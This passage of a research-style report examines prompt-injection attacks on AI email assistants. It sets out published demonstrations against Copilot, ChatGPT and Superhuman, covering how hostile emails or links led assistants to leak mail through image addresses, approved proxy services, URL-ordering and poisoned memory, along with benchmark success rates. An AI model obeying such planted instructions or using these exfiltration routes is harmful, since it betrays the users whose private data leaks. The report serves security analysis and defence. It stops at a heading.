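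The address was inside the target's own organisation, so this was not an attempt to send private mail to the attacker. The forwarded message would have been delivered only if the organisation had a mailbox by that name, and Trent doesn't say whether any of the targets did. But an assistant that followed this instruction might well follow one to forward private mail to an outside address, since it would use the same tool.

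Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and others recognised the injection and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't list any model that forwarded the message, but doesn't say whether the tested models had a forwarding tool.

In May, Bertiger and Wescott described attacks on assistants that manage mailboxes as "mostly proof of concept" and expected to see few of them until such assistants became normal. A single campaign five months later does little to contradict that. Trent gives no number of emails or targets, and describes the technique as still experimental.

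Sublime also had a commercial interest in the subject. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a product page, lists a company post about stopping email prompt injection dated 21 October, the day before Sublime observed the campaign. Its competitors have the same interest. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), an article on how attackers poison AI tools, also promotes the company's own email protection. None of this suggests that the emails were invented, and Sublime's posts from May and June reproduce the code of several, so other researchers can examine them. But each company chooses which emails to write about, and strange ones make better articles than ordinary ones. The published samples are good evidence that attackers are trying prompt injection, but they can't reliably show how often.

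### Why counts from the web don't apply to mail

Researchers can measure prompt injection much more systematically on public web pages than in email, because anyone can download the pages and check the result. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), using about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. They then used automatic grouping and manual inspection to separate real instructions to an AI from tutorials and news articles that quote them.

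Fewer than half of the matches remained in the final count, which was 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about eight pages in every million, or one host in 87,000. On these figures the practice is rare, although Khodayari and colleagues call it widespread. However, a search for known phrases will miss any injection that is worded differently. The researchers found another 3,312 injections through two search engines for internet-connected machines, but these can't be used to estimate a rate because they searched specifically for pages that contained the phrases.

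The web figure of eight in a million is not a reliable estimate for hostile emails, because website operators had themselves planted about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Many operators do this to defend their own property, either by keeping AI companies from copying their pages or by detecting automated visitors. Across all the sources, the researchers counted roughly 4,000 injections meant to protect data and 3,000 meant to identify AI bots. This defensive motive doesn't apply to hostile emails, whose senders are trying to get at other people's property.

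The nearest equivalent to a hostile email is an injection that a visitor leaves on somebody else's site, for example in a forum comment. Khodayari and colleagues found only 220 of these, or 1.8% of the Common Crawl total. Even this figure can't be applied to email, because a comment stays on a page until an AI system reads it, whereas an attacker can send an email to a chosen person, or to a million people in a day. Filters also remove many hostile emails before they reach an assistant.

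The survey is a model for the measurement that is missing for email. A mail company could publish how many messages it scanned, how many its search flagged, and what proportion of the flagged messages were found on inspection to contain instructions to an AI. Microsoft came closest, giving daily counts and checking some of the messages, but it didn't say how many it checked or how much mail it searched.

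### Whether anyone has lost mail this way

In their reports, none of these companies names a person or organisation whose mail was stolen through a hostile email. Addison writes that prompt injection has "a handful" ("une poignée") of attested victims but identifies none of them. The article's two examples are HashJack, a technique that affects AI web browsers, and ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT that let a hostile email extract private data through a connected mailbox. Addison describes ShadowLeak as though criminals had used it, but cites no case of this. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Researchers have shown that such thefts are possible on several real products.

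The lack of a named victim is only weak evidence that nobody has lost mail. A filtering company sees an email arrive, but it generally can't see what an assistant does with it. To confirm a theft, an investigator would need a record of the assistant's tool calls or of the data that left, and the company that runs the assistant is the most likely to have one. The company that runs the mail system, as Google did in the Drift case, might not be able to confirm a theft from its own records. If an assistant forwarded a message while following instructions in a hostile email, those records might show only that the user's authorised software had sent it.

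## Researchers' demonstrations on deployed assistants

In six cases published between June 2025 and September 2026, researchers extracted private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and the mail app Superhuman. Four of the attacks started with a hostile email. SearchLeak started with a link, and Check Point's attack on ChatGPT started with a shared conversation, but both reached a mailbox.

### How a demonstration works

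Researchers usually start with a test account on the real product. They make sure its mailbox contains private details, send it a hostile email from outside, and then act as the victim by asking the assistant an ordinary question. They also control the destination for the stolen data, often a web server. If the private details appear in that server's log, the attack has worked. They then tell the vendor privately and publish only after it has fixed the flaw.

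In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware describes an attack on ChatGPT and gives an unusually full timeline of how it was reported and fixed. On 26 September 2025, Radware reported the attack through Bugcrowd, which receives such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd asked for more detail and reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware published its findings in January 2026.

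One successful demonstration shows that an attacker could get data out of the mailbox in a real product, and a vendor that ships a fix has in effect confirmed it. It is harder to tell how often the attack would work on other people's accounts, because researchers choose what is in the mailbox and what the user asks, whereas a real attacker has to guess. Researchers can also rewrite the hostile email until it works. Attempts that fail completely are rarely published, so published cases can't show what share of assistants have such a flaw.

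| Case and product | What the user had to do | Data reached | Outbound channel | Report and fix | Known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask a question for which Copilot retrieved the hostile email | Anything Copilot had at hand for the answer, including mail and files | Image address, passed on by a Microsoft Teams service | January 2025; May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
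| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT with Gmail | Ask for research on the day's emails | A name and address from an HR email | Web request from OpenAI's servers | 18 June 2025; early August 2025 | None reported |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT with Gmail | Ask for any task involving Gmail | Personal details and contacts' email addresses | Series of web requests from OpenAI's servers | 26 September 2025; 16 December 2025 | None reported |
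| Superhuman | Ask for a summary of recent mail | Full text of several emails, parts of more than 40 | Image address that submitted a Google form | 5 December 2025; 8 December 2025 to 11 January 2026 | None reported |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link to a Microsoft site | Email titles in the published example; potentially mail, calendar and files | Image address, passed on by Bing | Report date unpublished; early June 2026 | None observed |
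| Check Point's finding, ChatGPT with Gmail | Open a shared conversation and send a message | Email data | Notes on a service shared by all accounts | Report date unpublished; fixed before 8 September 2026 | None reported |

Researchers describe EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent as "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to open the hostile email or click on anything in it. The victim did still have to use the assistant in a way that made it read the email. In SearchLeak, the victim had to click a link but did not have to type a question, because the link already contained one. The attacker could therefore control what Copilot searched for.

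### EchoLeak and the barriers in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats. An outsider who can't query Copilot can still add to the material it searches by emailing an employee. In January 2025 Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, built a working attack that used this route, called EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) treats EchoLeak as a new kind of vulnerability, but Willison saw it as an extended version of a data-theft method that had already worked in a dozen products.

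Microsoft had placed several barriers between a stranger's email and the outside world. One was a detector meant to keep prompt injections in incoming text from reaching the model. Aim worded its email as ordinary instructions to the recipient, and the detector let it through. Aim points out that such detectors are hard to train because good collections of real prompt injections are scarce.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email from the mailbox. It fetches only material that seems relevant to the user's question, so an email about one narrow subject might never reach the model. Aim wrote its email to match many workplace topics. It reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects, but doesn't say how often. The lack of a retrieval rate is the biggest gap in the evidence about how well EchoLeak would have worked on a stranger's mailbox.

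Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the outsider's text was alongside the organisation's confidential material, and no rule prevented the text from referring to that material. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more powerful one to open files it could not open on its own.

The attack still had to send the data to the attacker. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter recognised only some ways of writing a link. The user would still have had to click any link the filter missed, so Aim had Copilot produce an image instead, which a browser requests automatically.

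A content security policy allowed the browser to load images only from sites Microsoft had approved. Aim therefore looked for an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, but this worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service worked without an invitation. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, as the policy allowed, and the server passed the data to the outside address.

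Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have led the user to the hostile email, but instructions in the email also suppressed the citation. According to Aim, the attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had fetched. Each answer could leak only what was in the context at the time, so the attack could not expose the whole mailbox at once.

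Microsoft owns Copilot and runs the mail system, so EchoLeak required no third-party plugin and no OAuth token held outside Microsoft. An organisation that had banned every outside app would have been just as exposed. Aim knew of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent the attack.

In the academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) report that Microsoft began repairs in April 2025 and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. According to the study, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside mail. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside mail in some situations, though this may leave out useful information.

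Reddy and Gujral also rate eight kinds of defence by which steps of the attack each would stop. They judge that labelling outside text as untrusted would not have been enough to prevent the data leak, but that strict limits on where images can load from would have been. The ratings come from reasoning rather than measurement. Reddy and Gujral attribute them to "our tests" in one passage, but state elsewhere that they worked from published material and ran no experiments. Copilot already had limits on image loading, and a single approved service was enough to defeat them.

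### Superhuman and the website that kept what it received

*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes a test of the assistant built into the mail app Superhuman. The user asked for a summary of recent mail, and the assistant fetched everything from the last hour, including a hostile email that the user had not opened. It followed that email's instructions and put the contents of other messages into the address of an image. The user's browser requested the image as soon as it displayed the answer.

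Like Copilot, Superhuman allowed images only from approved sites. One of these was docs.google.com, which probably looked safe because Google runs it. But the same domain hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form that accepts answers through the web address. When the browser tried to load an image from such an address, it submitted the user's mail to a form that PromptArmor controlled. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identifies the root cause as a rule that approved a domain that stored whatever data arrived in such a request.

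Copilot's and Superhuman's lists of approved sites had the same weakness: they recorded who owned a site but not what it would do with a request. Microsoft's Teams service passed the data on to another server. Google's form stored the data for the form's owner to read, so an attacker using it didn't need a server.

PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails containing financial, legal and medical information from a single answer. In another test, it obtained parts of more than 40 emails from one answer. The browser's network log showed the text of the emails inside the image address, which is direct evidence that the text left the user's machine.

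The assistant could also open web pages to answer questions, and PromptArmor found that it would open any address, including one containing text from emails. The list of approved image sites did not restrict these requests, so removing docs.google.com from it would not have been enough to stop emails from leaking.

Superhuman Go, another of the company's assistants, had a similar flaw with images. In that test, a user viewing a web page of customer reviews asked whether anything in Gmail would help answer the negative ones. Hostile text on the page made the assistant send out financial figures from an email. Grammarly's document assistant also had the image flaw, but it seemed to read only the open document and the user's requests, so an attacker could steal much less.

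PromptArmor sent its report on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first fix on Tuesday, with more on 18 December. PromptArmor reported further findings on 5 January, and Superhuman released more fixes on 11 January, the day before publication. PromptArmor doesn't describe the January findings, so they may have been separate flaws or ways around the December fixes.

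Switching off the feature was crude, but it protected users within three days of the report. Copilot users waited about four months for the full EchoLeak fix, and ChatGPT users waited almost twelve weeks for the ZombieAgent fix.

### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and ChatGPT's web requests

ShadowLeak sent data out from OpenAI's servers, whereas EchoLeak and the main Superhuman attack used the user's own browser. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report, and a user who connects Gmail can include the mailbox among those sources. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which a hostile email caused the agent to open a URL containing an employee's name and home address, which it had found in another message. The user saw no sign of this, and an employer monitoring its own computers and network could not have seen the request either, because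 it never passed through them.

Radware is unusually open about its failed attempts. The agent rejected a direct request for the data and several reworded ones. Radware found it fairly easy to convince the agent that the task was legitimate, but much harder to get it to open a suspicious address with personal data in it. OpenAI's restrictions were inconsistent, so the same request could fail on one attempt and succeed on another. Radware reports that after several rounds of rewriting, the attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests.

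The 100% success rate is less informative than it looks because Radware doesn't say how many tests it ran. At the 95% confidence level, ten successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and a hundred in a hundred with one as low as 97%. Either way, the rate applies only to an email that Radware had already tuned to this agent and mailbox.

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, about seven weeks after the report. Radware says it heard nothing until OpenAI acknowledged the flaw on 3 September. After the fix, ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as it had received them. This stopped the model from attaching a user's data to an attacker's address, as Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026) explains.

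Radware got around this rule by 26 September, eight days after it published its ShadowLeak advisory. In ZombieAgent, the hostile email supplied a set of complete web addresses, and ChatGPT revealed the data through which ones it opened and in what order. This complied with the rule because ChatGPT did not alter any address. The method is probably too slow for large amounts of mail, but it could leak something short, such as a name or a login code.

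Radware also used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, a feature that carries information about the user from one chat to the next. ChatGPT then leaked data before answering any message, even in new chats. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connected app, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connected app afterwards. Radware also tampered with a medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

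ZombieAgent could also spread. The hostile email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which could then send the same email to each contact. The attack would work only on recipients who used an assistant with the same flaw, so the number of addresses collected is a poor guide to how far it would spread.

OpenAI's next fix covered links in email. According to Particle News, the agent may now open such a link only if it appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it directly. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger explains that OpenAI builds its own index with a crawler, a program that visits public web pages. An address that the model has just put together from someone's mail won't be in the index. Rehberger thinks attacks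 have become more complex but OpenAI has not solved the problem.

### SearchLeak, a year after EchoLeak

In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another way to get mail out of Copilot. The attack used Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's mail, meetings and files. A link to the search page can include a query, and Copilot treated the text of that query as instructions. An attacker could therefore prepare a link that, when clicked, made Copilot search the user's mailbox and put the result into an image address.

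The link could arrive by email or in any chat app. It led to a genuine Microsoft site, so software that blocks links to suspicious domains was unlikely to stop it. No hostile text had to be in the mailbox, so a scan of stored mail would not have found the attack either.

Microsoft's safeguard turned any active content in Copilot's answer into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished the answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by the time the safeguard took effect.

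Varonis got the request past the list of approved image sites by using Microsoft's Bing, which was on the list and has an image search that fetches any picture address it receives. Bing's server then contacted the attacker's, much as the Teams service had done in EchoLeak. Aim had printed Copilot's list of approved sites in its 2025 report, and Bing was already on it, so Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak had left another approved service that would pass data on.

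Varonis recommends checking approved lists for any site that fetches web addresses supplied by a user. This check would have flagged Bing and the Teams service, but not Google Forms, which stored the data itself.

The published example extracts the title of an email, which can expose a login code if a service puts it in the subject line. Varonis says the attack could also reach message contents, calendar entries and private files, since Copilot has the same access to them as the user. That is plausible, but the example demonstrates less than PromptArmor's test, in which the attacker received the full text of several emails.

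Microsoft rated the flaw critical. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on CVSS, a standard severity scale, and that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). None of these ratings estimates how many people would have fallen victim to an attack.

### A channel between two ChatGPT accounts

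ChatGPT can write code and run it in a container, an isolated environment that should have no contact with the internet or other users' containers. The code sometimes needs extra software, so OpenAI let the containers download packages from a shared internal service. In a report of 8 September 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point showed that this service connected accounts that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

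Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that a container could attach notes to files on the service, and a container belonging to another account could read them. An attacker could leave a command in a note and later collect the result. Check Point called this a "shared clipboard".

The attacker first had to plant an instruction telling the victim's ChatGPT to look for the command. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this, none of which used email. The user could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom version of ChatGPT that an attacker had set up. The mailbox was only the target, so a filter on incoming mail would have had no malicious message to catch.

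In Check Point's test, the victim sent ChatGPT an ordinary message and received an ordinary answer. In the same turn, ChatGPT read the victim's connected Gmail account and sent the data to another ChatGPT account. The only visible sign was a label reading "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail, too late for the victim to refuse.

The data stayed within OpenAI's own systems until it reached the attacker's account. ChatGPT did not have to open an outside web address to transfer it, so OpenAI's rules about links would not have stopped the transfer.

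In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had already described another way out of the same code environment, a hidden route from the container to the public internet that could carry a user's messages and uploaded files. OpenAI had closed that route on 20 February, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI has also retired the internal service from the September report, and the channel was gone before Check Point published.

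### Whether anyone else used these flaws

Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is stronger evidence than silence from a research team, because Microsoft runs both Copilot and the mail system and can look for traces of an attack. However, the published accounts don't specify which records it searched or how far back they went. ThreatCluster cites Microsoft and the news site BleepingComputer for the statement that nobody had observed a SearchLeak attack.

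Radware and PromptArmor report no abuse of the flaws they found, but they could see only their own tests, not other people's accounts.

TechRadar's headline, *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, overstates the evidence, since the only mail theft the article describes is Check Point's own demonstration. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports Check Point's statement that a later, real compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, originated in the same shared service, but it does not suggest that anyone lost mail in that incident.

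### What the vendors fixed

The published fixes mostly closed outbound channels. OpenAI limited which web addresses ChatGPT could open after ShadowLeak, tightened the limits after ZombieAgent, and retired the service that Check Point had used. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak dealt with links and images. Microsoft also reportedly offered an option to exclude external mail, which would keep some hostile text away from the model. Varonis doesn't describe Microsoft's repair of SearchLeak, and PromptArmor says little about Superhuman's repairs except that it decided to switch off features.

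None of these accounts describes a change that made a model reliably refuse the hostile instructions. OpenAI says it designed Safe Url, its safeguard for web addresses, for cases in which the agent is already following an attacker's instructions. If the agent is about to send information from the conversation to an outside party, Safe Url either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) also treats the web address itself as the risk.

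A fixed rule on outgoing data applies however persuasive the email is, but it covers only the channels its designers thought of, and researchers soon found others. Less than two months after ShadowLeak was fixed, Radware had a way around the fix. These rules also don't prevent false summaries like those Barracuda described.

The repairs still seem to have made attacks harder. Radware could at first make ChatGPT send a name and address in a single request, but after the fix it needed a series of requests. Varonis could get data out of Copilot again only if a user clicked a link, and Check Point's method worked only if the victim used a conversation or prompt that came from an attacker. Different teams chose these targets for their own reasons, so the sequence of attacks is only a rough guide to how much protection the fixes have added.

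## Controlled tests of assistants that read hostile email

Radware's 100% success rate against ChatGPT came from one email that its researchers rewrote until it worked. To learn how often hostile emails succeed in general, researchers have to choose a set of attacks in advance, try all of them and count the failures. Universities and AI companies published several tests of this kind in 2026. The main result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted. Published rates range from 0% to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the tests were designed.

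### How a test works

Researchers set up a mailbox, either a simulation or a test account on a real service, and give the assistant an ordinary task such as summarising the inbox. They plant a hostile email among the messages it will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of hidden text with instructions for an assistant to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The researchers record separately whether the assistant finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. They need both scores because an assistant that refused to read any mail would resist every attack but be unable to do the task.

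Deciding whether an attack succeeded takes more than reading the assistant's final reply. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found that agents built with software kits from OpenAI and Google often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. The replies alone would have made those attacks look like failures, so Chen and colleagues checked what had changed in the mailbox or account. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, counted an attack as successful only if the hostile text had influenced the assistant and the attacker's goal was achieved, so that mistakes the text hadn't caused were left out of the total.

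These tests mostly measure what happens once the assistant is reading the hostile text. Anthropic, for example, chose the scenarios for its web-browsing test so that the model would always encounter the attack. A real attacker has to get that far first. The chance that one email leads to a theft is roughly a product of four chances, each of which assumes that the step before it worked:

chance of theft = chance the email reaches the inbox × chance the assistant reads it × chance the model obeys × chance the data gets out

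A laboratory rate measures how often the model follows the attacker's instructions and, if the test includes working tools, some of what happens afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that half of an attacker's emails got past the spam filter, that the assistant read one in five of those, and that nothing blocked the outbound channel. A 10% laboratory rate would then mean a 1% chance of theft for each email sent. The real numbers will vary a lot between products. An assistant that summarises every new message reads nearly everything that arrives, but one that searches the mailbox to answer a question may never open the hostile email. Aim's report on EchoLeak does not give the share of hostile emails that the assistant read.

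### AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is the best-known early test. It has 97 tasks in simulated settings that include an email account, a bank and a travel service, and it combines these tasks with attacks to make 629 security test cases. The models of the time failed many of the tasks even without an attack, and the attacks worked in only some cases.

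Developers still use AgentDojo to compare designs that isolate email content from actions, but it is becoming dated. Chen and colleagues criticise it for always placing hostile instructions at the end of fixed tool results, which real attackers would have no reason to do. The attacks also stay the same whatever the assistant does. A model could become good at resisting this kind of text without becoming much better at resisting other attacks.

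In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, which began in December 2024, human contestants wrote emails to a simulated mail assistant and tried to make it take an action its user had not requested. The organisers varied the model, the defences and the way the assistant retrieved mail. Contestants could change their approach when an email failed. The 839 participants made 208,095 different submissions, an average of about 248 each, which is far more tries than most tests give an attacker.

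### A real Gmail account

To test in conditions closer to everyday use, Zhao and colleagues connected OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, to a working Gmail account that they controlled. They ran the agent with each of five models on the same 50 hostile emails, which combined ten ways of presenting an instruction with five goals.

The hostile emails tried to make the agent send an outsider a summary of recent private messages, send files about a cryptocurrency wallet, switch off the computer's firewall, run the attacker's program or transfer cryptocurrency. The researchers used another language model to judge each run. If the goal would leave evidence, such as a sent message or a payment, they also checked for it.

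| Model | Successful emails out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 20% | 10–34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 12% | 5–24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 6% | 1–17% |
| GLM-5 | 3 | 6% | 1–17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2% | 0–11% |

The intervals are calculated from the study's counts with a standard formula and do not appear in the study itself. The formula treats the 50 emails as a random sample of hostile emails, which they aren't, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 is probably real, but the order of the models in between could easily change if someone repeated the test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would have made the uncertainty clearer, and that the judge came from the same family as one of the models it judged.

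Across all five models, 23 of 250 attempts succeeded, or about 9%. Only a fifth of the emails were designed to steal private mail, so the 9% doesn't measure how often mail theft succeeds.

Hostile instructions were far more dangerous in a group chat than in an email. When the researchers put them in a group chat, all 15 attempts succeeded with every model. They traced this to OpenClaw's software, which passed messages from any member of the group to the model as though the user had written them. Emails reached the model labelled as tool output. Ye and colleagues had found that a model may disregard such labels, but the difference here suggests that a correct label is still much better than a wrong one. It also means that a developer can undo the benefit of a well-trained model with one bad decision about how to pass text to it.

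The study is from May 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

### Attacks that a machine has tuned

Chen and colleagues built simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, and 3,876 tasks in which someone tries to misuse an agent. An automated attacker wrote the hostile material and revised its approach based on whether each attempt had worked. People then reviewed the results.

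Attacks succeeded much more often than in the Gmail test. Agents built with Google's kit carried out 55.7% of the attacks in which a third party targeted an innocent user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best in the study, with a rate of about 25%. Agents were more vulnerable in Gmail, WhatsApp and calendars than in payment, shopping and travel services. In one example, an agent with access to Gmail and a customer database treated a forged email thread as its user's approval of a request and sent confidential records to the attacker.

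The overall success rate of 55.7% probably overstates the chance that a hostile email will work. It includes attacks through tampered tools and instruction files, which succeeded more often than text planted in the agent's surroundings, such as an email. Chen and colleagues also tuned each attack against a stand-in agent and kept the effective ones, so the collection contains few of the clumsy attempts that a real inbox would receive. Their rates therefore describe a capable attacker better than an average one.

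Zhao and colleagues cite another OpenClaw study from 2026, ClawSafety, which ran 2,520 trials in an isolated environment and found several leading models vulnerable.

### Figures from the AI companies

AI companies usually publish a system card, which reports safety test results, with a major new model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives unusually detailed figures for prompt injection. Some come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from those contests that had worked well across different models and used them in 37 scenarios.

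Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice. The company trained Shade on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. The card includes results in coding tasks for two versions of Shade, the second trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Size | Attack success rate | Rate with extra safeguards |
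|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | 0.1% for one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not tested |
| Coding, earlier Shade | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, Shade | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

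Attack success rates for one model in one document range from below 0.1% to almost 57%, and none is specifically for a mail assistant. An assistant that reads Gmail through a connector is probably closest to the "tool use" part of Gray Swan's collection, where no attack succeeded within 15 attempts. If the assistant operates a webmail page by looking at the screen and clicking, the computer-use part is closer, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%.

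The high figures for coding mostly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests, which passes some of them to Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through its responses. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded. Users would get the same mixture of models, so the combined rate describes the product fairly. The filter, though meant to prevent harm, left users more exposed to prompt injection.

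In most of these tests, the extra safeguards were probes, which automatically check whatever a tool returns for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, Anthropic also used a second check that can block a dangerous tool call, and no attack got through both. With 110 scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.7% of such scenarios, at the 95% confidence level.

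Comparisons with other companies' models need caution. On Gray Swan's collection, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic says these models may or may not have had additional safeguards switched on. It also leaves out models that contestants attacked, because the attacks suit those models especially well. That is reasonable, but it means the comparison includes only models that have not yet been targeted in a contest.

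New attacks can quickly change a test's results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the model's attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test was 2.0%, compared with 2.8% for Fable 5, according to the news site The Decoder. In the September card, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%, respectively. Anthropic had also begun to include answers from fallback models, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

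Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), from 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The numbers for Fable 5.1 shouldn't be applied to Fable 5.2.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate. For another model, GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI reported a score of 97.13% against indirect injection in October, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If that score is a share of attempts, about one attack in 35 succeeded. The score against direct injection was 99.99%, so the model was weaker against attacks in text from outside sources, which a mail assistant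 reads constantly.

The security firm PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* test, which is built around long office tasks, is the only known test in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an obvious interest in having the hardest test. But if the claim is right, a model with a perfect score on every other known test was still vulnerable to attack in a harder one.

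### What a 1% rate means after a hundred emails

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each malicious email independently has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% if the attacker sends 1,000 emails.

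Real attempts are not independent, and the average success rate doesn't show why. A 1% rate could mean that every hostile email works once in a hundred tries because the model's responses vary, in which case an attacker gains by sending the same email again. It could also mean that one email in a hundred works every time and the others never do. Resending a failed email is then useless, but an attacker who finds the effective one can use it on every similar assistant.

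Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates at which very strong attacks succeeded against it in a Gray Swan test. These can be compared with the rates the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Reported chance of at least one success | Chance if attempts were independent |
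|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred. Some scenarios seem to have been hard to break however often the attacker tried. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, success would be almost certain within 25, but the actual rate was 78.6% after 200.

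Anthropic's cards report that the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 in coding tasks and broke 27 of 40 scenarios. If each attempt had had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have been enough to break practically all 40. This suggests that the successes were concentrated in some scenarios.

The calculation can also be too optimistic, because an attacker who sees an email fail can write a better one. The hundredth attempt may then be more likely to succeed than the first. But the chance of success may also fall if a mail filter learns to recognise the sender, or if the company that runs the assistant notices the attempts and fixes the weakness. None of the tests measures the combined effect over weeks of real use.

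The expected number of successful attacks doesn't depend on whether the attacks succeed independently of one another. If assistants read a million hostile emails and 0.1% of them succeed on average, the expected number is 1,000 either way. But if the outcomes are linked, successes can cluster, so one campaign might fail in nearly every mailbox and the next might succeed in a great many. Anthropic's own example assumes the worst of these outcomes, an email that goes to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it.

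### Can training make a mail assistant safe?

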